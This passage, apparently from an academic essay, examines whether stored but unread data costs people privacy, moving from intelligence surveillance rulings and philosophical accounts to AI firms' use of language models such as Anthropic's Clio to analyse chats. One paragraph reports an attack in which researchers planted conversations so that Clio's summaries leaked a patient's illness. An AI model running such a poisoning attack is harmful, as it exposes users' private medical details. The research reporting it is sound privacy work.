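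The argument that nothing happens to unread messages is strongest when the agency deletes them at once, and weaker for stored data. The committee found that British agencies had disciplined and in some cases sacked staff for "inappropriately accessing personal information".

### British rulings in 2023

The Strasbourg court examined the law as it stood in November 2017. Britain has since replaced it with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's warrant for bulk interception. Ni Loideain doubted that this approval process was independent enough.

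Liberty argued before the Court of Appeal (2023) in London that the new Act did not meet the *Big Brother Watch* requirements in several respects. Price reports in *The Data Brief* that the judges dismissed the appeal except on two matters. According to Liberty (2023), the judges held that the rules for sharing material from bulk personal datasets with other countries were unlawful. They also told a lower court to reconsider the safeguards for journalistic material that the agencies obtain through bulk hacking.

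In another case, in January of that year, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled that the domestic security service, MI5, had held large amounts of data unlawfully since late 2014 (Brick Court Chambers, 2023). At least one of MI5's systems lacked proper safeguards for retaining, reviewing and deleting data.

### Legal interference and privacy loss

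As in Germany, a state that has interfered must justify it, under Article 8 by showing that it acted under a clear and accessible law, pursued a legitimate aim, and did no more than was necessary in a democratic society. Judges are right to require this justification early, even if nobody has yet learned anything from the data, because people cannot easily challenge secret surveillance themselves and a court cannot undo an analyst's reading of a message.

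Article 8 protects correspondence as well as private life. A postal official who burns a letter unopened interferes with the sender's correspondence without learning any of her secrets. A court can therefore find that GCHQ interfered with someone's rights by capturing her email, and leave open whether she lost any privacy in the philosophers' sense.

A person can also lose privacy without any interference under Article 8, which restricts only public authorities. Macnish's couple, for example, lose privacy when a passer-by overhears them through an open window.

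The court's idea that interference increases by degrees is harder to match with either account of privacy. On the access account, the early stages could be a growing risk of losing privacy. Suppose software puts one in 10,000 captured messages in the index, and analysts open one in ten of those. The chance that someone will read the woman's email is one in 100,000 when GCHQ captures it and one in ten once it is in the index. But if the email matches nothing and the system deletes it, the risk has passed and she has lost no privacy, though the court would still say that GCHQ interfered with her rights.

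If privacy is understood as effective choice, it is lost when data is captured, which is consistent with the interference beginning at that stage. But on that view capture, the first stage, should be one of the most serious, and the court considered it the least serious.

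## Data the NSA and GCHQ stored and did not open

The Strasbourg judges could treat storage as an interference without deciding whether it takes away anyone's privacy. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using imagined cases in which someone could easily learn a private fact but does not. Menges calls these threatened loss cases, the philosopher William Parent's term, and describes what Snowden revealed as "a gigantic, real-life threatened loss case".

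Public reactions to Snowden's disclosures divided along similar lines. US senator Rand Paul and World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee said the agencies had invaded people's privacy. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said the "disciplined operation" of two of the agency's programs protected people's privacy. Macnish suggests in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* that the two sides were using different definitions of privacy, one based on control and the other on access.

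To judge storage by itself, suppose an agency stores the woman's email to her brother on its server for a year without any person or program examining it.

### The X-ray device and the diary

The earliest of these cases comes from a 1975 article by Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagines that her neighbour invents an X-ray device that lets him see through walls. She loses control over who can look at her, because he can see her even when she is at home with the doors closed. But in her view he violates her right to privacy only by "the actual looking", as Munch quotes her, not by gaining the power to look.

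In Parent's 1983 version of the case, the inventor has already focused the device on the house but refuses to use it. The householder cannot control what the inventor could find out, yet Parent thinks the inventor has not invaded his privacy. Thomson was writing about the right to privacy and Parent about the state of having it, so someone could agree with Parent that the householder has lost no privacy and still think that aiming the device at his house wronged him.

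In Macnish's diary case, a man leaves his diary in a café, returns half an hour later and finds it on a stranger's table. She tells him that she kept it shut because she knows how intimate her own diary is, and that she made sure nobody else read it. He is enormously relieved. Macnish concludes that the man lost control of the diary for 30 minutes but lost no privacy.

The man's relief is weaker evidence than it looks. He could be relieved to learn that he lost no privacy, or that he lost no more than he already had by leaving the diary behind.

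The agencies also set out to collect the data, whereas the stranger came across the diary by chance. Macnish answers this objection with the example of a spy who points a laser microphone at a couple's window. The couple become suspicious and play loud music at the glass, so the spy hears nothing they say. He has wronged them by trying to listen, but their conversation has stayed private. Deliberate collection can therefore make an agency's conduct worse without causing a privacy loss.

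Another objection is that an email account is a private space, like a bedroom. Someone who walks into a bedroom uninvited intrudes even if they already know exactly what is in it. Macnish accepts this point for agencies that hack into an account. He compares interception in transit to a courier carrying a letter in a borrowed briefcase and letting officials scan the briefcase, with its owner's permission, without reading the letter. He concedes that this might still invade a private space. The comparison also depends on the owner's permission, which an agency that secretly taps a cable may not have.

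### What Macnish still finds wrong

Macnish does not think that the agencies' conduct was harmless, because someone who holds private information can do harm without reading it. He imagines that the diary's owner is a public figure with something to hide. The stranger has not opened the diary when the owner comes back, but she sees from his face that it contains something damaging, pretends to have read it and demands £100,000. The owner has lost no privacy, but he is worse off than if she had read every page out of curiosity and never mentioned it.

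Macnish tells four versions of this story, varying whether the stranger reads the diary and whether he attempts blackmail, and concludes that control is neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy. The four versions support only the claim that control is not necessary, because the owner has lost control in all of them and keeps his privacy in two. To show that control is not sufficient, Macnish needs a case in which someone keeps control and still loses privacy. He offers a possible example elsewhere in the article, a man who chooses to show a friend a personal letter, but many philosophers deny that this man loses any privacy.

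Macnish's other complaint is about risk. He borrows a scheme from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, who asks of any risky decision who makes it, who would benefit and who would be harmed. While the owner has his diary, he is all three. Once someone else has it, she decides whether to read or sell it and would benefit, while the owner would be harmed. Wolff compares this arrangement to that of bankers before the crash of 2007–08, who took large risks with other people's money. An agency that holds the woman's email is in a similar position, because it decides whether to open the message and she bears the consequences.

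An agency might leave the data it stores unopened because of its principles or the law. But secret organisations cannot easily prove this to the public, so Macnish thinks it is reasonable for people to assume the worst. He recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether the guard is watching, so they behave as if he always is. The East German secret police called their surveillance "Operational Control of Persons". Fear of being watched can produce the chilling effects that Solove accused Posner of ignoring, even if the state has read nothing.

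This fear cannot explain why storing the woman's email is wrong, because she never learns that the agency stored it. In her case only the risk remains, and it ends when the agency deletes the message. Macnish's argument is stronger against the programmes after June 2013, because hundreds of millions of people then had reason to think that an agency might hold some of their data.

Macnish calls arguments about privacy "a red herring" in this debate because officials can reply that they intrude only in justified, targeted cases, but have no such answer to complaints about risk and insecurity. This is advice about how to argue with the agencies, and critics could follow it whichever account of privacy is correct.

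### The case for counting lost control as a loss

Julie Inness, whose 1992 book Macnish treats as the most thorough defence of the control account, thinks that these so-called threats are often real losses. In one of her examples, a woman hides under her bed because a peeping Tom is looking through her window. In another, two friends step into a closet because someone is trying to overhear them. According to Inness, the people hiding would say that their privacy was being invaded rather than threatened, because they had to hide in a place that was supposed to be under their control.

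Macnish replies that people speak loosely when they are angry. He agrees that the peeping Tom invades a private space by looking into the bedroom, but denies that having to hide is a further loss of privacy. He compares the friends in the closet with two guests at a crowded party who notice a man standing alone nearby and decide to finish their conversation outside. The man threatened the privacy of their conversation, but they protected it by leaving.

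Even if Inness is right about her examples, they do not show whether the woman loses privacy when her email is stored, because both involve someone trying to look or listen, and nobody is trying to read the woman's email. Menges reports a broader argument from a reviewer, that privacy matters because it keeps other people from gaining power over us, and someone who can open our messages whenever he likes already has that power. Menges agrees that the woman loses something valuable but denies that it is privacy. He admits that he and his opponents have conflicting intuitions on this point.

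The broader argument is hard to limit. If someone else's ability to find out is enough, then a person loses privacy when a skilled burglar moves in next door, even if the burglar no longer steals. A defender can reasonably reply that this loss is tiny and that an agency with a searchable copy causes a much larger one, but this makes the size of the loss depend on how likely or easy it is for someone to look, which is what Macnish means by risk. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call an increased risk a loss.

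### Stopping a flow and being its source

Menges agrees with Macnish about the diary but still thinks that privacy is a kind of control. His argument starts from cases that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in 1969. They appear to show that people can be morally responsible for things they could not have avoided doing, although it seems natural to think otherwise.

In a later version that Menges quotes, a neurosurgeon named Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones showed any inclination to vote for John McCain, the chip would make him vote for Barack Obama. Jones decides on his own to vote for Obama, so the chip does nothing. Because of the chip, he could not have voted any other way, yet he seems responsible for his vote, which his own beliefs and wishes explain.

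Menges gives a matching case about the diary. The stranger has firmly decided to read its last entry by three o'clock, and she is too strong for the owner to stop her. He returns at 2.55, unaware of her plan, tells her he is worried about how forgetful he has become, and asks her to read what he wrote about it that morning. She reads it because he asked. He lacked what Menges calls leeway control, an effective choice about whether she would learn what the entry said. But he was the source of the information flow, as Jones was the source of his vote, and on Menges's account this preserves his privacy.

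Menges applies this to the NSA by imagining that its stored data show that Anna emailed her psychotherapist on Friday at noon. As long as nobody has looked, Anna can still tell the agency's staff herself, and she would then be the source of what they learned. If an employee looks first, she can no longer be the source. Menges therefore thinks Alexander was right that the NSA did not diminish people's privacy as long as nobody accessed their information.

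The parallel with Frankfurt supports this conclusion only indirectly. Jones casts a vote and the diary's owner makes a request, so in each case something happens and we can ask who brought it about. No information flows while the woman's email sits unread on the server. She has source control only because Menges defines it conditionally: if the information flows to anyone, it does so because she let it. An agency could hold every letter she ever wrote, with no way for her to get them back, and she would still have source control until someone opened one. This version of the control account therefore offers little to people who favour the account because they dislike being at an agency's mercy.

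Menges has other reasons for preferring the source control account. If earlier events make every event inevitable, perhaps nobody ever has an effective choice about anything. Accounts based on effective choice would then seem to imply that nobody has any privacy, even about a diary locked in a safe. The source control account avoids this problem because a person can be the source of a flow of information even if things could not have gone differently. Source control also explains much of why privacy matters. If an employer learns of a worker's illness from someone else, the worker loses bargaining power, and sharing a secret with a friend expresses trust only if the friend hears it from the person it concerns.

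Menges adopts Macnish's objections to the agencies' conduct, which concern fear and risk, and adds an objection about power. Whoever holds the data could, for example, use it to target political campaigns at particular voters. Like Macnish, he thinks these harms matter more here than any loss of privacy.

### Annabel's DNA

Macnish and Menges agree about data that nobody reads but disagree about information that people choose to share. If the diary's owner asks the stranger to read an entry, the owner loses privacy on Macnish's account but not on Menges's. Asgarinia argues that each account needs a correction, and that the corrected accounts give the same result in every case.

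Asgarinia's main example is Annabel, who has a rare genetic disorder that she wants to keep private. She donates her DNA to a study of a much more common disease. In one version, Brian, a researcher, learns from the sample that she has a gene on chromosome 6 related to type 1 diabetes. Asgarinia thinks Annabel loses no privacy, because she gave the sample for this kind of purpose. In the other version, Brian works out from the same sample that she has the rare disorder, and Asgarinia thinks she does lose privacy.

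According to Asgarinia, Menges's account misses this loss because it covers only how Annabel's DNA was obtained, and she gave it willingly. Menges could reply that the disorder is a separate fact, which Annabel never shared with anyone, so this is already a loss on his account. Asgarinia objects that he does not say how to treat inferences. In her corrected version, a person loses source control when someone obtains or infers information about her against her preferences.

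She also narrows the access account. On her view, accessing someone's personal information takes away that person's privacy only if she intends to keep the information private, or if whoever accesses it has reason to think she does. The diary's owner therefore loses no privacy by asking the stranger to read an entry, and neither does Annabel when Brian finds the diabetes gene.

Asgarinia tests all four versions on six cases. Privacy is lost in two of them under the original source control account and in five under the original access account. Under both corrected accounts, it is lost in the same three: when Brian infers the rare disorder, when a passer-by reads a diary that the wind has blown out of its owner's bag, and when a visitor to someone's office reads that person's private diary. The owner of the unopened diary in the café loses no privacy under any version.

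The corrected accounts agree partly because both refer to what the person wants and both require someone to obtain the information. As Asgarinia words them, they can still disagree. Suppose Annabel would happily tell anyone about her disorder, but a confidentiality form gives Brian good reason to think she wants it kept secret, and he looks for it anyway. Annabel loses privacy under the corrected access account because of what Brian has reason to think, but not under the corrected source control account, because he has done nothing against her preferences.

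This gap makes no difference in the case of the woman's email, since on both accounts she loses no privacy until someone learns something. But Annabel's case shows that stored data can eventually expose more about people than they knew it contained. Her sample might sit in a freezer for ten years without any loss of privacy on these accounts, then reveal a disorder that nobody could have detected when she gave it.

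### Violations without a loss

If Macnish and Menges are right, a woman keeps all her privacy while her email sits unopened on an agency's server. Many people would still say that the agency has violated her right to privacy. Munch's "alignment challenge" is to explain how someone can violate a person's right to privacy without affecting her privacy.

One answer is that the right to privacy is about control, while privacy itself depends on access. In *Too Much Info*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020) defend a control account of the right, not of privacy itself. In *I Know What You'll Do Next Summer*, Mainz (2021) presents the same account of the right alongside the view that people have privacy to the extent that others lack certain kinds of access to information about them.

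Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's main example is a man named Smith who secretly taps the telephone of his neighbour, Jones. Jones is on holiday for several months and never uses the phone, so Smith hears nothing. Smith does learn that the phone was not in use, but Mainz and Uhrenfeldt point out that he would have violated Jones's right to privacy even if a fault in the tap had hidden that too. An account of the right to privacy that requires actual access cannot explain this violation.

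They argue that the right protects Negative Control, which is the ability to stop someone who is trying to get the information. Jones lost it because Smith was trying to listen and Jones could not prevent it. They reject two other kinds of control. One is the ability to get information across to someone. A man who puts his fingers in his ears to avoid hearing about a colleague's sex life takes away the colleague's ability to tell him, but obviously does not violate the colleague's privacy. The other is what they call Republican Control, which a person has only if nobody else is able to get the information. Thomson's neighbour removes it as soon as he invents his device, and they agree with Thomson that he has not yet violated the right.

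They also require that another person be responsible for the loss of control. If the wind blows a diary open on the pavement and a man picking it up for its owner cannot help reading a few lines, he violates nobody's rights. They think this requirement also explains the café case, in which the owner lost control by forgetting his diary.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt conclude that the NSA violates people's rights when it puts their information in its database, even if no employee ever looks at it. This conclusion fits their definition less easily than they suggest, because a person loses Negative Control only when someone tries to get the information. If storing a message counts as trying to get its contents, the NSA violates people's rights as Smith does. If it doesn't, the NSA has gained only the ability to look, like the neighbour with his device, and has not yet violated anyone's rights. In a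 later counterexample, Jones has a gadget that can detect Smith's tap and shut it off, but he chooses not to use it. Jones keeps Negative Control because he could still stop Smith, yet Smith seems to violate his right anyway. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt have since accepted that this counterexample refutes their original definition.

### A right against risk

Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, shows how someone who ties the right to privacy to access could reach similar verdicts. He imagines a prisoner whose cell has a hatch that only other people can open. The hatch may seem to violate the prisoner's right to privacy even if nobody opens it. Lundgren explains this by arguing that the right also protects people against others who put their privacy at substantial risk. In another of his examples, a hacker removes the protection from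 someone's personal files in a cloud service, so anybody can open them. It seems reasonable to say that the hacker violates the owner's right even if nobody opens them.

The word "substantial" is needed because almost anything can slightly raise the chance that someone will learn a secret. But it also makes it hard to say whether storage violates the woman's right. If the chance that an analyst will open her email is one in 100,000, as in the illustration from GCHQ's filtering, the risk to her may be too small to count. Yet if the agency holds a billion such messages, it can expect to open 10,000. Under an account based on each person's risk, there may be no violation against anyone until an analyst opens a message, even though the agency knew from the start that it would open thousands.

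Lundgren also considers a hatch that cannot open, though the prisoner doesn't know this. The hatch poses no risk to his privacy but may still change how he behaves. The account could cover this case too if the right protected people from being made to believe, or suspect, that their privacy is at risk. Lundgren thinks this extension would confuse the right to privacy with a right to know that one's privacy is safe. He leaves open whether anyone should adopt even the simpler version, since his aim is to show that an access theorist can explain these intuitions.

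Munch raises two objections. First, it is controversial whether rights in general protect people against mere risks, and he would prefer an explanation specific to privacy. Second, he describes a woman, Shoshana, who reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. She violates Linda's right even though the risk that she would learn a fact about Linda was close to zero. The second objection works only if access means knowledge, because under Lundgren's account, accessing someone's private matters also violates their right. Reading a diary would count as access if perceiving its contents is enough, as Munch and Mainz proposed in their earlier paper.

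### A right to robust privacy

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) that people have a right to robust privacy, which is privacy they would keep even if others' plans or circumstances changed a little. As Munch quotes her, someone violates this right if he secures a position from which he can invade a person's privacy and intends to do so now, later or in some possible circumstance.

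This fits bulk storage closely. The agency kept the woman's email so that it could open it if anything pointed to her, and it was luck that nothing did. Other people can also obtain stored data and use it for new purposes. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book*, which introduces Véliz's work, describes how governments realised that the data that companies were already collecting could also serve law enforcement and espionage. If a person's privacy depends on nobody changing their mind about such data, it is not robust.

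Munch objects that Véliz has replaced the right to privacy with a right to something else. He also thinks too many acts count as violations on her account. In his example, Sophia buys an X-ray device, planning to spy on Miranda, but never does. Sophia has put herself in a position to easily invade Miranda's privacy, and she intended to do it, so she meets Véliz's condition. It seems clear to Munch that Sophia has not violated Miranda's right.

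He admits that this may seem to beg the question, since Véliz already accepts a broad view of what rights cover. He replies that an account that treats buying the means to spy as equivalent to spying leaves out what is distinctive about privacy. Someone who finds Sophia's purchase sinister enough to wrong Miranda will not be persuaded. But the disagreement matters little to the case of the woman's email, because an agency that stores a message has gone further than Sophia, who has nothing of Miranda's.

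### Steps in an inquiry

Munch's own account distinguishes Sophia from the man who hides a camera in someone's house and never watches the footage. A person inquires into a question if she wants to know the answer and takes steps to find it. Someone who looks up only to stretch a stiff neck is not inquiring into the weather, and neither is someone who is curious about the weather but does nothing to find out.

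The man with the camera is gathering evidence about what goes on in the house. His inquiry is incomplete because he never looks, but he has begun it, which makes it possible for him to violate the resident's right. Shoshana also inquires, although she gets everything wrong. Sophia has bought a device she could use to gather evidence but has not gathered any. Munch thinks she would begin to inquire only when she turned the device on Miranda.

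Inquiry matters to privacy because it is how people normally come to know things. If others take away someone's privacy by learning facts about her, it makes sense for her right to privacy to restrict their attempts to learn them. Munch offers inquiry only as a necessary condition of violating that right. Many inquiries into other people's lives are innocent, so a further argument has to show which ones are wrong.

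On this account, the NSA has done more than acquire the means to inquire, because it already holds the evidence, as the camera's owner does. Munch concludes that the NSA could be violating people's rights by collecting information it never looks at. Munch also notes that groups can inquire as well as individuals.

It is less clear that the agency was inquiring into the woman. It wanted to find terrorists and had no question about her medical test. Munch could borrow the German constitutional judges' argument about unmatched number plates, which works well for a check that covers everyone. The argument is weaker for an archive that nobody searches, where the agency has at most decided that it might one day have a question about her. Munch's account gives little guidance on whether keeping a message for that purpose is already a step in an inquiry or only preparation for one.

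Munch also discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Andrei Marmor, in which Bob is playing with his new X-ray machine and aims it at what he thinks is a bare wall in Mary's house. Bob is careless but not trying to find anything out. Marmor is inclined to say that Bob inadvertently violates Mary's right, and Munch concedes that his own account, as stated, cannot explain this. Munch proposes extending the account to people who take steps that could form part of an inquiry, even if they have no question in mind, much as the criminal law punishes negligent as well as intentional killing.

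The extension accounts for Bob's case but makes Sophia's more difficult. Buying a device could also form part of an inquiry, so Munch has to insist that only direct steps count, such as gathering evidence. The extension also covers agencies that capture messages by mistake. If a faulty filter stored the woman's email, the agency might have violated her right through negligence, even though nobody was trying to learn anything from the email.

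### The verdicts compared

The table shows the verdict each account gives on each case. Where nobody has applied an account to a case, the verdict follows from the account's definition. The access column uses Macnish's version, and Asgarinia's correction would change only the verdict on the entry that the owner asks the stranger to read. In the inquiry column, "yes" means that the act meets Munch's necessary condition for a violation, so the act can be one.

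| Case | Loss: access | Loss: effective choice | Loss: source control | Violation: Negative Control | Violation: risk | Violation: robust privacy | Violation: inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia buys an X-ray device to spy with and never uses it | No | Yes | No | No | If the risk is substantial | Yes | No |
| A stranger finds a diary and keeps it shut for its owner | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
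| The owner asks the stranger to read an entry | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| The stranger reads the diary in secret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man hides a camera in a house and never watches the footage | No | Yes | No | Yes | If the risk is substantial | Yes | Yes |
| Smith taps a phone that Jones never uses | No | Yes | No | Yes | If the risk is substantial | Yes | Yes |
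| An agency stores messages and never opens them | No | Yes | No | Yes, if storing counts as trying to get access | If the risk is substantial | Yes | Yes, if storing counts as a step in an inquiry |

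## Language models that read conversations in place of people

Nobody learns anything from an archive that no person or program examines. AI companies store more conversations than their staff could read, but they can have a language model go through them, describe what each user wanted and judge whether the request was harmful. Unlike an intelligence agency's search terms, which can only produce matches, a language model can rephrase a user's message, as a person might to show that she has understood it. If the model has understood it too, it may be wrong to say that the message has had no reader.

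### How Clio works

The AI company Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without employees having to read the conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*, the system works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
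2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the conversations accordingly. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
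5. The system arranges the groups into broader categories for employees to browse.

An Anthropic employee can see that many people ask Claude to interpret their dreams, but not who they are or what they dreamt. Anthropic also counts information as private if it identifies a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

In one test, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known in advance. It put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final summaries contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each, so a company can afford to have a model read almost everything.

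### What the summaries can reveal

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how three outside research groups each used it to study roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and percentages.

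Anthropic's staff checked every group description before releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They failed, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

These protections can still fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations. By planting conversations of their own, they often got the summaries to reveal a particular patient's illness, and the model that checks the summaries missed major leaks. They argue that Anthropic's audit does not rule out such an attack. Anthropic considers it possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because an attacker would not know when a study was taking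 its sample. If the attack worked on real data, the patient would lose privacy in the ordinary way, because a person would learn about her illness.

### When people read the conversations

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. This assurance covers research into general patterns, but when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts.

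In one such case, Tamkin and colleagues report, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but employees investigated, found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic did not punish users solely because of how Clio had grouped their conversations, since some might be innocent. Anthropic's separate safety classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing a creature's combat statistics.

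OpenAI also has people read ChatGPT conversations. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that outside contractors review anonymised conversations to evaluate the company's models, and that some sensitive information may remain visible. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team that could not keep up with disturbing messages. One woman who did this work felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

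AI companies report some conversations to the police. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 such referrals in that quarter. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic reported two conversations within six weeks. On the access account, these users lost privacy when employees or police officers read what they had written. It is harder to judge whether users lose privacy when only a model has read their conversation.

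### Macnish's understanding condition

In 2018 Macnish left open whether a machine's access to information could reduce someone's privacy. In *Mass Surveillance* (2020), he argues that a person loses privacy only when someone who can understand the meaning of her private information actually accesses it. He concludes that automated systems cannot reduce anyone's privacy by themselves, because they lack understanding.

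The understanding condition is plausible for human readers. If a burglar opens a letter in a language he cannot read, he sees every word, but the writer's secret is safe at least until he finds a translator. Macnish applies the same condition to software, so his test is understanding, whereas Posner's was sentience.

Macnish uses the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980, to argue that machines lack understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room while people outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He uses an English rulebook to look up which symbols to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. A computer also manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

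Macnish objects to mass surveillance for reasons other than privacy. In one of his examples, a robot records that a man has broken a law and starts legal proceedings against him. He may be in serious trouble even though nobody has formed an opinion of him.

The argument depends on the premise that automated systems do not understand what they process. In 2020 a reader could accept this because search filters and voice assistants did so little that resembled understanding. Language models do much more that resembles it, so that reason no longer holds. Their performance does not refute Searle's argument, which applies to any program, even one that answers perfectly. Anyone who accepts Macnish's conclusion about a system like Clio must therefore rely on Searle's argument, which philosophers have disputed since he published it, or on a similar one.

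### Whether language models understand what they read

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's *Artificial Persons* (2026) offers some support for the view that language models understand the conversations they read. It describes software agents built on these models as capable of "open-ended and highly competent reasoning across a wide range of domains". It also argues that a being could have a sense of justice and a conception of a good life without being sentient. If those capacities don't require sentience, understanding someone's confession probably doesn't either.

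Clio's design also supports this conclusion. Its first step works only if the model can identify which details of a conversation are private, and that depends on what the words mean in context. A town's name may be harmless in a question about the weather but may reveal who someone is in a story about her divorce.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, however, doubt that current systems have the capacities they discuss. Competent reasoning also need not involve understanding, since the man in Searle's room gives competent answers without understanding them. The 94 per cent result is weak evidence of understanding for the same reason, as much simpler software can sort conversations by topic fairly well.

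Claude also misreads conversations. In its advice to researchers, Anthropic describes a hypothetical study that asks Claude for each user's attitude to running. Claude would supply an attitude even for a user who had only asked for book recommendations, perhaps reasoning that someone who wants books prefers to sit still. It also tends to overstate how harmful a conversation is. Such mistakes make its summaries less reliable, but they don't show that it understands nothing, since reading too much into a text requires understanding some of it. People also invent answers when a form requires one.

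The disagreement is partly about what understanding is. Language models already have a good deal of it if it is the ability to restate a message, draw conclusions from it and respond sensibly. But if understanding also requires conscious experience, their performance does little to show whether they have it. Macnish's condition requires only a grasp of meaning, so he would need a further argument to add consciousness to it.

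If language models understand the conversations they process, then a model used to study 250,000 conversations has read all of them, and users have lost privacy even though employees saw only percentages. A government that used such models to filter intercepted messages could no longer say that most of them went unread. If the models do not understand, the users whose conversations Clio analyzes lose privacy only when a person learns something about them, either from a summary that reveals private details or from a conversation that staff open.

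These users may still lose privacy to Clio even though they have already told Claude everything, because the model that sorts the conversations is often a smaller one than the one that answered, and it starts with no memory of the exchange. A patient who confides in one doctor may still mind if another doctor at the same hospital reads the notes. If both models understand, then on Macnish's account the user loses privacy to each of them. Menges would not count the first reading as a loss, because the user was the source of what that model learned, and would count the second only if the user had not let it happen.

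### A confession that only a model reads

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has been stealing from the charity where he works. A second model reads the conversation and summarises it as "user admits to ongoing theft". It suspends his account for a day, then deletes the conversation and the summary, all without any employee seeing what happened.

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announces measures in ChatGPT that "interrupt harmful behavior" and point people towards help. When a user tries to find abusive material, OpenAI will show a warning, remove the flagged conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

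On Macnish's account, whether the thief loses privacy depends on whether the second model understands his confession. If it does not, he keeps his privacy even though he suffers a consequence, like the man whom the robot takes to court. If it does, he lost privacy as soon as it read the conversation. Deleting the text afterwards would not restore his privacy, just as burning a stolen letter does not undo having read it. The suspension makes no difference to his privacy in either case.

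### Privacy as an interest in how others see us

The philosophers David Elliott and Eldon Soifer reach a conclusion close to Macnish's by asking why people want privacy. In *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security* (2022), they argue that people care how others perceive them, and so choose what to reveal to whom. People can do this because they usually know more about themselves than others do. They also learn about themselves from others' reactions. A man who tries to be witty and gets no laughs may conclude that he is less witty than he thought. Elliott and Soifer think this process helps people develop as autonomous individuals, and they call the interest in it an interest in privacy per se.

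They distinguish this from security interests, which are interests in not being harmed by what others do with information, like Posner's instrumental interest in concealment. In their view, most people who say AI threatens their privacy are really worried about their security.

Elliott and Soifer's main example is a neighbour's cat. Being watched by the cat threatens privacy less than being watched by its owner, because the cat attaches no meaning to what it sees. To the objection that an AI system's profile of a person amounts to a perception of him, Elliott and Soifer reply that such systems are more like the cat. On this view, the thief has lost access to his account, which affects his security, but nobody thinks less of him.

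Elliott and Soifer's comparison with a cat was more convincing for the systems they had in mind, such as those that calculate credit ratings, than for a language model, which can write "user admits to ongoing theft". They also pointed out that people rarely see the profiles that AI systems make of them, so they cannot learn from these profiles as they do from other people's reactions. This is still true of the model that sorts conversations in the background. But the thief does see the chatbot's response to the confession, and may care whether it is sympathetic or disapproving.

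But he may care about the response even if no one thinks less of him. If a model reads the conversation and then deletes it, his colleagues and friends will not learn from it what he said. If privacy matters because of our relations with the people we have to live among, a model threatens it much less than one of those people would, even if it understands every word.

Elliott and Soifer's account also explains why it helps to remove names from summaries. They imagine a modest woman who must go out in public with only a small towel. She might do best to wrap it around her head, so that people who see her body cannot tell whose it is. Leaving names out of Clio's summaries protects users in the same way. The protection fails if someone recognises the user from the details, as an acquaintance of the thief might if a published summary mentioned a small charity in his town.

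### Machines that feel like company

Ryan Calo, an American legal scholar, argues in *Peeping HALs* (2010) that people react to machines with faces, voices or fluent speech as if another person were there. His concern applies regardless of what the machine understands. He cites an experiment in which 96 volunteers played a game that let them donate money anonymously. They gave about 30 per cent more when they saw a picture of Kismet, a robot with large eyes and an expressive face. In another study, people paid for their coffee more often when a picture of eyes hung above the collection box.

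Calo infers that such machines, such as a talking mirror in the bathroom, could leave people with too little solitude even if the machines collect no information. People need time away from others, when they can be irritable or foolish or try out an idea they might later reject.

These experiments measured generosity and honesty, so they are only indirect evidence about how people think and behave when alone. The argument also applies better to the chatbot than to the second model in the example, which the thief never notices. If he felt watched while he typed, he lost some solitude before anyone or anything summarised his confession. Solitude also differs from privacy as the access account defines it, because people can feel observed by a machine that takes in no information about them, or feel alone with one that sends everything to its makers.

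People can lose more privacy when they feel at ease with a machine than when it makes them uncomfortable, because they tell it more. Calo describes SGT Star, a virtual recruiter on the US Army's website that recorded everything visitors typed. At the time the army did not accept openly gay recruits, and he suggests that a young man might have asked the program about this when he would never have asked a human recruiter. Army staff could then have read his question.

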